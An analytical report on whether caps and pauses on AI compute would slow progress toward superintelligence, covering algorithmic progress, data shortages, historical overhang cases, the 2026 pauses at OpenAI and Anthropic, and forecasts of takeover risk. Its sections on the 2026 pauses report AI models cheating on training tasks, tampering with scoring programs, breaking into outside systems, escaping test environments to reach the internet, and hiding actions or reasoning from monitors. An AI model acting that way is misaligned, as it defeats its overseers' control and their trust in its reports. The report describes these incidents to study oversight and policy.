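Some algorithms also reduce compute by a larger factor in larger training runs. The transformer needs 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. It suggests that a decade of better algorithms might reduce compute by a factor of only 20 in a run of 10^16 FLOP, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues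 estimated. On this account, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale, and that part would end if compute stopped growing.

That conclusion rests on small experiments extrapolated across about five factors of ten. It also fits recent history imperfectly. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation. A freeze on compute would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress to some degree. That makes a factor of 2.5 too low if algorithms now improve by a factor of 3 a year, but a factor of eight holds only if a particular model is right.

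### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

If scarce compute pushed researchers towards more efficient methods, a freeze on compute would delay progress less. If algorithmic progress rose from threefold to fivefold a year, the same advance would take 1.7 times as long as it would without the freeze, rather than 2.5 times as long.

American export controls are the closest available test of a compute slowdown. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. If algorithms everywhere become several times more efficient each year, a company a few months behind should need much less compute anyway. DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of American models. Epoch AI thinks these two factors make the result much less surprising, though many people concluded that DeepSeek had innovated because it was short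 of compute.

The size of the Chinese lag also suggests that compute scarcity produced little extra efficiency. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the 16-fold American advantage that IFP estimated amounts to a lead of about a year. The actual lead is shorter, but distillation is enough to explain the difference. According to Second Thoughts, the controls have kept Chinese companies from training the most advanced models and from running AI on anything like the American scale.

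The controls seem to have limited Chinese companies' capabilities without making them unusually efficient. A worldwide cap could turn out differently, because it would also prevent the best-funded researchers from building larger systems.

### When data runs short

Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write extra examples, but they may struggle to produce useful ones for AI that outperforms them.

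Data affects how much developers gain from compute and algorithms, the only two factors in the 15-fold annual growth of effective compute. If extra compute were worthless without extra data, a data shortage would have the same effect as a freeze on compute and make the remaining time 2.5 times as long. If the shortage halved compute's contribution, measured in logarithms, effective compute would grow 6.7-fold a year and the remaining time would be 1.4 times as long.

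The two main substitutes for human-written data are synthetic data, which models write, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Both use compute. If a developer had to divert half its compute to producing data, it would face a one-time delay of about three months. Its progress would slow permanently only if the share of compute going to data had to keep rising.

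Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and programming. It suits AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. It is much less suited to biology, where experiments are slow, expensive and noisy. A data shortage might therefore delay superintelligence, which has to excel at nearly everything, longer than it delays AI that can automate AI research. Such an AI might then find ways around the shortage.

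Better data may already account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Companies have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often synthetic text, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If companies could not keep improving their data, the measured rate of algorithmic progress, 3 or 6 times a year, could fall even without restrictions on research. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, developers would need less and less data.

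### Whether AI had slowed by late 2026

The measures of capability show no slowdown. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, the best score was still rising by a steady 14 points a year, as it had since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had improved by only 6 points a year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that time horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onwards, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

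Annual growth in chip sales had fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold by 2024, but the index kept its pace. Compute may still be important, because the leading companies were increasing their own compute faster than the world as a whole. The index will be a better test of compute's importance once those companies can no longer take a larger share. It could also have stayed steady because AI's help in research made up for slower growth elsewhere.

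### How AI researchers could offset a slowdown

Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki of OpenAI, report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

The stretch factor also shows how much AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress to cancel a freeze on compute. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, AI would have to make that progress 2.5 times as fast, so that algorithms alone supplied the whole 15-fold growth. If they improve sixfold, the required speedup is 1.9 times. In either case, superintelligence would then arrive in four years, as on the current trend. Without the freeze, though, compute would grow while AI sped up algorithms, and in the threefold case superintelligence would arrive in about two and a half years. The freeze would therefore still delay it by a year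 and a half.

A software-only singularity would offset much more. Whether one happens depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research doubles. Progress speeds up without more chips if r is above 1, and slows if r is below 1 because good ideas become scarce faster than the AI workforce grows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had fully automated research, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a ceiling on compute would gain very little time.

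Tadepalli argues that a single number hides a second requirement. AI has to become capable of more kinds of research task, or the remaining human work will hold everything up. It also has to become cheaper to run, or a fixed stock of chips will support too few AI researchers to cover all the tasks it can now do. Progress accelerates on fixed chips and human labour only if both returns are above 1:

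efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = k × s × growth of time horizon / [(1 − σ) × growth of research] = 3.45

- k, set at 1.31, describes how quickly longer tasks become rarer in research work.
- s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software rather than compute, 46 percent on the figures of Whitfill and colleagues.
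- σ, set at 0.61, measures how easily one research task can replace another.

The capability returns appear comfortably above the threshold, but the efficiency returns are barely above it. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs within the range of published evidence, progress accelerates in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability that progress will accelerate. Whether it accelerates in the simulations depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run. Progress accelerates in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

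The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments or for training new models, which a cap would also restrict. Long training runs would also take time no matter how many researchers were waiting for the results. So AI researchers would probably offset less of a real freeze than they do in these simulations.

In Tadepalli's model, a government could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration by keeping the efficiency returns at or below 1, no matter how capable AI became, but it would first have to know what those returns were. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report their gains in algorithmic efficiency and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, since much of that information exists only inside the companies.

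## What past restrictions and the 2026 company pauses show

A slowdown gains less time if developers rush to catch up when it ends. Nobody has ever lifted a long restriction on AI, so the evidence comes from other technologies, two earlier episodes in computing, and the weeks in 2026 when AI companies paused parts of their own work.

### The search for overhang in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched for a technology that had progressed faster after an interruption. A case counted only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, halted its progress, and progress then sped up because an important input had kept improving. For a car that input might be the engine, and for AI it is chips.

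Heninger checked several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database of 135 entries and from 21 case studies. He also considered products that governments had banned and later allowed again. He found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Significant progress stopped in 1939, when factories turned to war production, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the pace of improvement jumped from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, according to a separate case study by AI Impacts. The burst lasted about two years, fell slightly short of the pre-war trend and was followed by another pause. Heninger adds that few people had much reason to build faster cars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have used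 a jet engine sooner and avoided the jump.

The graph of optical cable capacity best matched the predicted shape. Capacity stalled and then rose quickly back to its old trend. But the stall had a technical cause, since the new generation of cable needed three big design changes at once and most earlier generations had needed only one.

Legal bans gave no clear example either. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began in 1920. That doesn't suggest alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though Heninger couldn't find usable price data. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974.

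Heninger also points to expectations about nuclear power. American nuclear power stations were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until safety rules tightened and costs rose. Advocates of lighter rules hope to make construction about ten times cheaper. If they expected costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now, they would predict a millionfold drop. This is weak evidence, because it concerns expectations and, as Heninger accepts, the old trend would probably have ended anyway.

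He suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the people who won it usually fight to keep it. Investors and talented staff leave a field they think has no future. Companies that make the input may improve it more slowly when they lose a major customer. The first reason probably applies to an AI ban written into law, but less to a treaty that collapses because somebody cheated.

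Heninger concludes that AI progress would probably resume at its old rate or a slower one. But his evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because he doesn't say how many technologies met his first condition. Pauses in general are easy to find. For example, a list by AI Impacts includes a 16-year halt in the record altitude for crewed flight, starting in 1935. Pauses with an outside cause and a clean ending may be very scarce. If there were only a handful, one partial catch-up among them would not show that catch-up is rare.

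### Warships between the wars

A commenter on Heninger's study proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another parallel. The treaty almost stopped the great powers from building battleships, and its limits ended in 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in the meantime. Between 1940 and 1945 the US Navy grew from about 2 million to 11 million tons and added 27 large aircraft carriers to its existing seven.

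Heninger examined the case and found a pattern that resembled overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He didn't trust the figures, which mixed warships with support ships and seemed wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that a navy's size depended mostly on how threatened the country felt. Another commenter, who writes about naval history, made the same point about the carriers, arguing that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. Heninger left his conclusion largely unchanged.

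The treaty shows how countries behave under a limit. American engineers got better performance from ships of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually withdrew. A limit on AI training would give developers similar reasons to improve their methods or hide their work. Despite the cheating, the treaty greatly reduced battleship building for more than a decade.

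### A modern chess program on old computers

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment to find out how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. The experimenter simulated 10,000 matches with Stockfish 8, a much later program, and limited how many positions it could examine, as a slower computer would have.

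Stockfish, a modern chess program, needed about 68 million instructions a second to reach Kasparov's rating of 2850, and an ordinary desktop computer of 1994 could manage 70 million. A home computer running it could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), estimates that the program would have rated about 3,000 on a typical computer of 1997. At its widest, the gap between old and new programs equalled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

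The estimates of computing power could be wrong by up to 50 percent, which is small compared with a factor of 100. The experimenter also didn't reduce the computer's memory, which is a more serious limitation because a real machine from 1994 might not have had enough. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network program, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware. Since today's leading AI models are also neural networks, the result for Stockfish may not apply to them.

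The chess results are good evidence that computers can be powerful enough for a task long before anyone writes the software, as Shulman and Sandberg supposed. They provide little evidence about what happens when a restriction ends, because nobody had restricted chess programs. Programmers also found the improvements gradually. A gain of 100 to 1,000 times over the 22 years between Deep Blue's victory and the first tests in 2019 is about 23 to 37 percent a year, far slower than the threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

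### Unused money after GPT-3

Developers can also leave money unused. Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had revealed a large overhang of this kind. He estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment, so any of them could have afforded $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger. Jones feared that such projects would appear within months.

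He saw several possible obstacles. Engineers would have to connect hundreds of thousands of chips instead of hundreds. The chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a few projects a hundred times larger could exhaust the supply.

Nine months later nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase. Jones accepted that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed the money was available, but persuading the people who controlled it had proved much harder than he expected. A commenter had already suggested that this was because the research groups at Google didn't share OpenAI's belief that making models bigger would keep improving them.

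The growth did come, but companies used up the spare money through rapid, fairly steady increases over a longer period instead of one large jump. Jones's figures imply that GPT-3 took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Grok 4, five years later, took about 5 × 10^26, a thousand times as much. That is an average growth of about fourfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

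Companies might move faster after a cap on AI training, because their executives would already be convinced that larger models are worth the money. The chip supply and the difficulty of running a much larger system would still hold them back. Jones's forecast therefore supports partial catch-up over years more than full catch-up within months, but only for companies that face those obstacles when a cap ends.

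### What stopped in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted their work several times that year. The table lists the main cases.

| Company and month | Reason | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
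| Anthropic, February | A model was cheating in training | Training of Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier version | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic, April | Flawed training tasks | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks | About a month |
| Anthropic, April | Mythos was too good at hacking | Public release of Mythos | No end date given |
| OpenAI, July to August | Attack on Hugging Face | Some frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs |
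| Anthropic, August | Its models broke into real systems during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the riskier training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given |
| Anthropic, November | No particular incident | Main training of the next model | At least six weeks |

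### OpenAI's pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each type of work before restarting it. In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Astra had not taken part in the attack, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that early evidence suggested it might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading company had slowed work on one of its own models over such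 concerns.

OpenAI spent the two weeks isolating its training systems, expanding monitoring and strengthening alignment training, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller runs then restarted under stricter controls. The large run stayed on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would release the model soon, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

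Less than three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those days OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents escaped from locked environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. They also found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

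On 28 September, while training of its frontier models was still on hold, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It resumed training three days later.

### Anthropic's pauses

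Anthropic's longest completed interruption began in April, before the summer's incidents. By spring, the company was producing reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them, and some of those tasks rewarded cheating. It froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt its checking process, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks and brought those back only after repairing them.

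Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It also decided not to release Mythos to the public, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Selected partners later got access to a newer version, Mythos 5, without its usual protections against hacking, while ordinary customers got Fable 5, which had protections.

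On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. It paused outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. During the pause it built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and, in hacking tests, also ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some of the riskiest tasks still awaited human review. The outside critique *Anthropic has some alignment problems* calls the testing pause fairly minor and the training pause more important, though apparently smaller than OpenAI's.

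The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is different because it stops a large project before it begins. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic moved technical staff to security and alignment and began building computing systems that would make its models harder to steal. It had already fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei says he will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

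Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model can help build its successors. That is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

### Whether the pauses made AI safer

The clearest improvements are in security. OpenAI and Anthropic found specific flaws, and once a flaw is repaired, neither a model nor a thief can exploit it. But outsiders have had to take some of the results on trust. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security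 overhaul* (2026).

Evidence that the models themselves became safer is harder to interpret. OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time and Sol 59 percent. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did.

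Those are large differences, but OpenAI attributes them to several long-running projects, some of which changed the model's pre-training, so the pause can account for only part of the improvement. Rodriguez reports that Astra could also recognise many tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it had information that someone would read it. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

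Later events are also evidence against a lasting improvement. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Within four weeks, a research model had got onto the internet and OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing unauthorised behaviour. Either the new training methods didn't work reliably on later models, or the tests of Astra had missed something.

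Anthropic ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment, though it tested the work done during a pause rather than the pause itself. Its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with the program that scored it. The same model before this training behaved less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This is evidence that removing faulty tasks, as staff did in April, makes a model safer.

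But the April repairs were incomplete. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks, and it suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents it reported in July. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had also failed to reveal such serious misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules.

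### Progress and rivals after the pauses

Nobody can tell from these cases whether progress caught up afterward, partly because the pauses were so short. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by about 14 points a year, so a two-week delay would amount to about half a point and a six-week delay to about 1.6 points. That score rises only when a company releases a better model, and OpenAI had announced no release date for Astra before the pause, so there is no planned date to compare with the actual one.

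The pauses also left little time for an overhang to build. At its recent pace, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 5 percent in two weeks and 15 percent in six, compared with 35-fold over the three-year cap in the earlier example. Developers also continued smaller runs, so their methods could keep improving. A lack of sudden progress in October would therefore provide almost no evidence about what would follow a cap lasting years.

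Companies may lose more from a short pause than they used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay means giving up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China.

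It's unclear whether rivals gained anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back training in August, so neither shows what a rival would gain by training at full speed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of its November delay, so investors didn't punish it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But the price had been swinging widely since the company went public on 19 November, and a one-day rise reflects what investors expect rather than what rivals actually gain.

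A fair test would need similar companies that didn't pause, and none is available. The companies usually stopped just after a serious incident, when they would have improved their security anyway. Anthropic might have fixed many of its 18,000 weaknesses without postponing any training. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when they had done enough, and most of what is known about the results comes from them. A government cap lasting several years would apply to companies that hadn't volunteered, and some of them might spend the time looking for ways around it.

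## What forecasters and surveyed researchers estimate

The company pauses of 2026 were too short to show how a long slowdown would change the risk of catastrophe, so estimates of that change rely on judgement. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post from the AI Futures Project, gives a worked example in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and well-run regulation reduces this to about 40 percent.

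### Four ways to pace American companies

The project offers the US government four options, starting with the simplest. It would work through them roughly in order, but would use only one of the middle two.

| Option | Example rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving outside customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Safety research can also improve capability |
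| Lag on models used for research | Only AI trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on monthly risk | Each company may add at most 1% existential risk a month | Somebody has to estimate the risk |

The project treats the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume. If dangerous capabilities still seemed far away, it might skip the pause.

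The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their required safety research, because auditors would struggle to tell it apart from capability research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. Publication could make safety research less useful, though, since companies wouldn't want to run experiments on their best models if that would reveal the methods behind them. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent, allow some secrecy, and raise the share once the rules worked.

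A nine-month lag has little effect when AI improves slowly and a large effect when it improves quickly. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might therefore see the rule as a small burden and accept it. The rule would also delay the moment when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's post, one reader objected that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned, and thought it would be hard to define when a model's training had ended.

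The project prefers the risk cap, provided the government can run it competently. Several outside bodies would get the same access to a company as its employees. They would estimate how much risk the company would add over a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates. A company could lower its risk without slowing down, for example by withdrawing a model that had tried to align the next one to itself, or by choosing an algorithm that was safer but only a tenth as efficient. Under fixed shares of compute, neither step would count in the company's favor.

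Fixed shares also gain most of their extra time early in takeoff. The project aims to gain more of it late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research, although early pauses mostly did better in Gan's simulations.

The cap depends on the assessors' judgement, which makes it easier to abuse than a rule about compute. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A company might also keep its risk low this month while neglecting research that would take years to produce results.

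### Where 75 and 40 percent come from

Both percentages come from imaginary assessors, who expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months. The 40 percent figure is for a risk cap under which the United States stays ahead of China. The AI Futures Project says that it chose the numbers "for the sake of example" and that it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI is to align. It doesn't derive either percentage, and Gan's model can't confirm them because it uses both as inputs.

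It does give reasons to expect some reduction. Companies would have more time for safety work, and the United States could lose some time without losing its lead, because China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built one. If the companies slowed down and improved their security, they might end up with a larger lead. These reasons suggest that the risk would fall, but they are as consistent with a fall to 65 percent as with a fall to 40 percent.

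The 40 percent figure is the project's guess at what the United States could achieve without China's cooperation. An international agreement such as Plan A could gain years or even decades.

The project also converts the 40 percent into a monthly cap. It assumes three leading companies and arrives at an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each. That is about right if takeoff still lasts 18 months, which makes 54 company-months:

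1 − 0.99^54 = 42 percent

But the cap is supposed to give people more time. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the same average would allow much more risk in total:

1 − 0.99^90 = 60 percent

Keeping the total at 40 percent over 30 months would require an average of about 0.57 percent. A monthly cap must therefore be stricter for a longer takeoff, or the delay cancels much of the benefit.

The project accepts that even a 1 percent risk per month is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. But the project thinks companies might find it extremely hard to get the risk down to 1 percent while AI is improving so quickly.

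The percentages also depend on what counts as a takeover. The project mentions both the point when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre and the point when more than a billion people are dead. Assessors who used the earlier point would report a higher probability than those who used the later one, even if they all expected the same future, because some companies might lose control and then regain it.

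Regulation can reduce the risk only if it is working in time. In August, the team's median forecasts for AI that fully automates software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post went through the legal steps and thought an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Others worried that companies give outside evaluators access voluntarily and could withdraw it as soon as the findings threatened their plans. If there is only a one in five chance that the system is working in time, and takeoff otherwise runs at full speed, the overall risk is 68 percent (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 75).

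The deadline may have moved closer since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the project, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

All members of the team are confident that aggressive pacing would be good by the time AI can automate software engineering, but they disagree about slowing down immediately. In August, some thought an immediate slowdown would be clearly good on average, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. Starting early would mostly lengthen the period before takeoff, so its value depends on how much of the danger comes that early. It would also give the government practice.

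### Which pace researchers prefer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research group led by Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences and in a leading journal. The newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

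| Preferred pace | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Faster than now | 34% |
| Current pace | 29% |
| Slower, but not much slower | 25% |
| Much slower | 9% |

Equal numbers therefore wanted faster and slower progress. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5 percent in the 2023 edition.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. The answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face and the other events of 2026, which may have changed many people's minds.

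The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. Only 34 percent preferred slower progress, so presumably at least a sixth of the researchers saw a risk of 10 percent or more and still didn't want a slowdown. They may have thought that the benefits of AI justified the risk, or that a slowdown wouldn't reduce it.

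Some of those who wanted slower progress were probably worried about dangers other than superintelligence. While 83 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, only 46 percent were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. Support for more safety research was much wider, at 72 percent, but a respondent could want that without wanting to slow work on capabilities.

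In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 percent said developers should slow work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. This survey and the earlier one differed in their questions and respondents, so the apparent shift since 2024 may not reflect a change in opinion. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

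### How wording and selection affect the answers

Small changes in a question can move forecasts by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some were asked for the year by which this would have a 50 percent chance of happening, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability by fixed dates, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent 34 years away. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

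Answers about extinction varied less. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* on the surveys that four versions of the question produced similar results in 2023, with medians of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other.

The choice of respondents can matter much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey, taken at a Harvard event on AI risk, that adapted one of the AI Impacts questions. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. But the Harvard version also added a note about "unimpeded" progress, and more than two years of AI development separated the surveys, so selection can't explain the whole gap.

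*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no respondent has a record of predicting superintelligence correctly. Researchers do have a record on smaller milestones. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. If even one manuscript meets that standard, AI reached the milestone almost two decades earlier than they forecast. Nobody has evidence that researchers are better at predicting the effects of a slowdown.

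### Forecasts of arrival and forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives each group's median estimate of when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours: 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute also asked in late spring 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of the world's population.

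To learn how forecasters think the pace of AI progress affects risk, someone has to ask them directly, because their views can't be inferred from their forecasts of when AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Two forecasters could both expect powerful AI in 2030 and put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, while one believes that a five-year delay would halve the risk and the other that it would double it.

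Most of the individual estimates that spread in September 2026 don't mention the pace of AI progress. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI did mention pace, reportedly giving 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

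Williams did not give a number for a world that slowed down, so we can't use his estimate to judge the value of a slowdown. Even if he had, the comparison would cover only the first three years, and a slowdown can lower the risk in those years without changing the eventual risk.

Readers can also mistake what a forecast measures. The institute's expert panel estimated that 23 percent of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

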